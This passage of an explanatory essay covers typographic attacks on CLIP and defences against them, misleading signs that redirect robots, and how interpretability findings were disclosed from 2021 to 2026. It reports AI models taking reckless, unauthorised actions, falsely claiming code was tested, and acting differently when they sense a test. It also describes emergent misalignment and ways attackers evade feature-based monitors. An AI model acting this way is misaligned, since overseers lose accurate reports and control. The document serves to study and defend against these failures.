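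Hufe and colleagues also checked that the selected heads cause the problem by making them attend more or less to the picture. The attack became correspondingly stronger or weaker. This is better causal evidence than the 2021 article offered for any of its stereotyped neurons.

They also tried the method on a CLIP model adapted to detect skin cancer. On one set of images, misleading text cut the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the heads turned off, it scored 81.4% on the same attacked images. The altered models lost between 8 and 30 points on a test of word recognition, so they are unsuitable for tasks that depend on reading text.

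At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, running a text detector on each picture and blurring any text it found. Blurring beat their own method on attacked ImageNet pictures at every model size, by 1.7 points in the smallest model and nearly 11 in one of the larger ones, with hardly any loss on ordinary pictures. This weakens the case for interpretability as the best source of a practical defence. Interpretability did show where the weakness lies, though, and it led to a repair that adds no computation at run time, because the heads need switching off only once, whereas the blurring defence has to process every image.

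### What the 2026 methods changed

Dyslexify needs labelled images and must remeasure accuracy for every candidate head. Its score also shows only where a head attends, and a head might attend to text without passing on its content. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) addressed both problems.

They drew many random directions in the space of a head's output and treated each as a possible concept. Most such directions mean nothing, but the space is small enough that some should line up roughly with something the head represents. For each direction they asked how much more of it the head would pass on if it attended slightly more to patch $j$. The answer is

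$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score before normalisation, $A_j$ the attention after it, $V_j$ the strength of the direction in that patch and $F$ its attention-weighted average over all patches. If the positive values concentrate on patches with text, the direction probably has to do with reading. The researchers averaged this over all directions and pictures, and by default picked the heads that scored more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. They needed 1,280 pictures, with text added at known places but no category labels, and less than a minute of computing for each model.

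In November, Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). They trained a network much like a sparse autoencoder to split each head's output into features. One of their two methods for choosing heads compares the pictures that make each feature fire. A feature for mallards fires for pictures that look alike, while a feature for a piece of lettering fires for pictures that share only the lettering. Heads whose features mostly fire for dissimilar pictures are therefore likely to be the ones that process text.

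The November method also records how strongly each selected head normally contributes on pictures without text, and suppresses the head only when its contribution is unusually large. The earlier version switched the heads off permanently. The table gives average accuracy across five sizes of CLIP, on ordinary pictures and on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes.

| Method | Ordinary pictures (%) | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) |
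|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Hufe and colleagues, as first reported | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, July | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, November, heads always off | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, November, heads off when needed | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The method in the last row almost eliminates the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures but gives up some protection. In the largest model, the loss fell from 2.9 points to 0.4. Small differences between the rows mean little, partly because the July and November papers report somewhat different starting accuracies for one of the sets. Suppressing a head only when it detects text probably doesn't preserve the model's ability to read, since the head is then suppressed whenever there is text to read.

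All these figures are for CLIP used alone. Hufe and colleagues had warned that their repair might not carry over to systems like LLaVA, which use the vectors of individual patches as well as, or instead of, the class token. People now mostly use systems of this kind, and the July paper tested the repair on three recent families of open models, switching off the heads' output for every patch. On questions about pictures with misleading text, accuracy rose by about 1 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3 and almost nothing for InternVL3.5, compared with gains of 15 or 20 points in CLIP.

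### Signs that a machine should obey

False labels can't fool a model that can't read, but a delivery robot using one would also miss a "Do not enter" sign. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested how misleading text and speech affect a model that can use both. They gave a small open model a spoken instruction and asked it to pick the matching task for a robot arm, and it chose correctly in 90% of 200 trials. When they added a voice and on-screen text naming a different task, it picked that task in 70% of trials. No robot carried out the choices. Further training on clips with misleading speech reduced the success rate of spoken attacks on the WorldSense benchmark only modestly, from 60.6% to 52.0%.

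Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the underlying difficulty "trust boundary confusion". Their example is a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT", which may direct a car around a roadblock, belong to a car park unrelated to the journey, or have been put up to send the car off a cliff. The words are identical in all three cases, so a filter that removes all text would make the car miss the detour, while a system that follows all text would send it off the cliff. Most earlier tests had assumed that a model should always ignore text added to the scene.

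The researchers therefore paired user instructions with helpful signs and with misleading ones, in image-editing tasks and in household tasks for a robot. They scored each model by whether its plan moved towards what the sign called for. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled the conflict badly. Models that could read a sign correctly often ignored it when planning, and models with better spatial perception were more easily swayed by misleading signs than by helpful ones. Six existing defences blocked too many helpful signs.

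Chang and colleagues' own defence divides the work among several agents and separates perceiving the scene from deciding what to do, so that the system can assess a sign before acting on it. It kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, much better than any filter. They report that it also worked on a physical system. However, the main evaluation used only 250 editing cases and 100 household ones, and the researchers decided which signs were helpful. One sign they classed as helpful reads "The microwave oven is out of use". A hoaxer could put the same sign on a working microwave, and the picture would contain no evidence that it was false.

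## Disclosing problems found inside models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers outside OpenAI were able to learn how to switch off CLIP's reading heads because the company had released the model's weights. Many later models in which researchers have found problems are closed, so their developers decide how much outsiders can check.

No later researcher, laboratory or policy appears to cite the 2021 article as a model for disclosure, so it is a precedent only in that later cases can be compared with it. It may have influenced later practice through Chris Olah, who co-wrote it and went on to co-found Anthropic, an AI company that publishes a great deal of interpretability research, but nobody seems to have documented such influence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits earlier articles in Distill with laying the field's foundations, but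 for their scientific ideas rather than their handling of disclosure.

### Whether to publish at all

By 2023, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether to publish interpretability research. Their main worry was that understanding a model better can also help people build a more capable one, bringing forward the dangers the research aims to reduce. One proposal was to compare how much each result would help make AI safer with how much it would help make AI more powerful. Researchers would show the riskiest results to a few trusted colleagues first and publish the rest widely. On this view, a few important results account for most of the benefit or harm, so publishing five minor results safely teaches researchers little about the effects of publishing a major one.

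Opponents of secrecy replied that far fewer people work on interpretability than on making models more capable, so publishing helps the smaller field more. They also pointed out that interpretability had contributed very little to making models more capable. That record is weak evidence if the tools were not yet good enough to help with anything. Some researchers expected interpretability to contribute more to capabilities as it improved, because anyone who understood a language model well enough to write an equally good one by hand would probably also know how to improve it.

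Others thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, since research too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. A practical argument for openness was that software tools improve because thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes, which can't happen within one trusted group.

The worry about capabilities hardly applies to the 2021 findings, because knowing that a neuron responds to both "Muslim" and "Attack" doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. The typographic attack raised a concern about misuse instead.

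Barez and colleagues discuss misuse in more detail. If a researcher publishes how a model refuses dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model can look for requests that don't trigger that mechanism. An attacker who knows which features a monitoring system watches can try to write inputs that don't activate them. Barez and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn to hide information from published methods. CLIP only matches pictures with text, so OpenAI had no reason to worry about this in 2021.

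Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes not to publish it. If the analysis concerns failures of a deployed model, researchers should first work with its developer on a fix. But they oppose restricting interpretability research itself, because openness lets outsiders replicate results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. They also suggest that developers test their systems against attackers who know every safeguard, since publishing the details of a system that passes does little harm. They set no deadline for the developer and don't explain what a researcher should do when there is no fix.

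### When there is no patch

Fixing first and publishing later is standard practice in computer security, where people call it coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a program reports it privately to the company responsible for the program. The company reproduces the fault, judges how serious it is and writes a patch, and the two sides agree on a date for publication. The finder often sets a deadline so that the company can't ignore the report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Until the patch is ready, secrecy protects users because few attackers know about the fault. Afterwards, publication gives users a reason to install the patch.

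A stereotyped association in a model fits this scheme badly. It can do harm in ordinary use, without an attacker, so keeping it secret mainly hides it from the people it affects and from developers who might otherwise test for it. There may also be no patch to install, since deleting one neuron probably wouldn't remove the association. Retraining might weaken it, but the new model would need testing again. If the weights are public, the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

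Someone who finds a problem inside a model also may not know whom to tell. OpenAI made CLIP, but other groups have built it into systems such as LLaVA or used it to select training data. Warning everyone who had built on CLIP would in effect have made the problem public.

The typographic attack is closer to an ordinary vulnerability, since it needs an attacker and has partial fixes, such as blurring any text in a picture before the model receives it. But other people would soon have rediscovered an attack that needs only a pen, so delaying disclosure would have gained little. Coordinated disclosure makes more sense when a company runs the model itself and can change the system for every user at once.

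### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Three later disclosures used interpretability. Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied bias in hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why some versions of GPT-4o gave malicious answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests, included findings from model activations.

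| Disclosure | Whose model | In public use? | Weights public? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | Their own company's | Released for research | Yes, smaller versions first | None for the stereotyped neurons |
| Karvonen and Marks, 2025 | Several companies' | Yes | For some of the models | Yes, for anyone who can edit activations |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Their own company's | GPT-4o yes, the malicious versions no | No | Brief further training |
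| Anthropic, September 2026 | Its own | Yes, but the findings came from an early snapshot | No | None given for the individual findings |

Karvonen and Marks tested whether commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and several open ones would choose to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. The models showed very little bias when given simple prompts that warned against discrimination. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

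This is a problem for any policy of waiting for a fix before disclosure. A developer who relied on the simple test would have concluded that a warning in the prompt had fixed the bias. The bias also went against the usual stereotypes, so a researcher who had found only a stereotyped feature inside one of these models could easily have predicted a bias in the wrong direction.

Ordinary tests of behaviour found the bias, and interpretability supplied the repair. Using a separate set of invented cases, Karvonen and Marks computed the model's average activations for White and for Black people, $r_+$ and $r_-$, at each layer. They took the difference between the two averages, divided each component by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $u$. The repair moves every activation $v$ to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

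$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u), \qquad v' = v + (b - v \cdot u)\,u$$

Because $v' \cdot u = b$ for every input, that direction no longer carries information about race. The researchers did the same for gender. Setting the component to zero instead had left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

After the repair, bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The repair also worked when the only hint of race in a résumé was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

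Karvonen and Marks released all their code, data and logs. But the repair requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can apply it only to the open models. An employer using one of the commercial models could learn of the bias from the paper but would have to wait for the developer to address it.

Other researchers had already published their discovery that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues began with this problem and produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

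To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then raised each of these to see whether the model became malicious, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and lowering it suppressed the behaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

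The same paper reported that further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers on the main test, although some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level. The feature could also give early warning, because its activation had already risen when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment.

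Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They knew what behaviour to look for, could elicit it easily, and had the model from before and after a short period of training. They found the toxic persona feature among the top 100 even without using the test questions, but they do not know whether the whole method would work on a problem nobody had noticed. Goh and colleagues had none of these advantages when they looked through CLIP's neurons.

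The paper also disclosed that a version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. OpenAI used this version for internal evaluations and had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders had no access to it, so they depended on OpenAI to report the problem.

Outside researchers could not examine the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o because the model's weights are closed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) instead studied four models with public weights. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. To find where these features came from, they searched a million web documents from an open training corpus and found recurring stories about villains and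 domination. Outsiders can't trace the terrorism neuron in CLIP this way, because CLIP's training data is not public.

An attacker can also learn from Vetter and colleagues' results which kinds of feature to raise. But anyone with a model's weights can already make it malicious by fine-tuning it, so publishing the results probably adds little to the danger.

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures covered models it was about to release or had just released. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals, and that its activations indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive.

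For the September system card, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns a model's activations into written descriptions. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with the model's written output in transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic lists ten patterns. In one, the model leaves out a caveat that it internally represents as important. In another, it represents the situation as a test and takes an unauthorised action anyway.

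Anthropic gives detailed examples of two of the patterns. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively in test runs, although the model had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". A reader could have caught this fabrication by checking which tools the model had, without looking inside it. If the descriptions are accurate, the activations add evidence that the false report was not an innocent mistake.

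Anthropic judged that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, but readers have little evidence with which to check this. The company does not report how often each pattern occurred, and all the activations came from an early snapshot, so some of the patterns may be absent from the released model. Outsiders also can't run the autoencoder on the model, whereas in 2021 anyone could open Microscope and see which images activated a neuron. But Anthropic controls access to the model and can change or withdraw it, which OpenAI could not do with CLIP once the weights were public.

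In November the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos available to organisations on application. This time Anthropic quantified one internal finding. A judge model used evidence from the activations to score, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated a situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

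*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on LessWrong three days after the release, credited Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this awareness but found the reported results incomplete and confusingly worded. The more important objection was that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it represents a situation as a test, the safety results are too favourable, and without that estimate nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Goh and colleagues left a similar gap in 2021 with the terrorism neuron.
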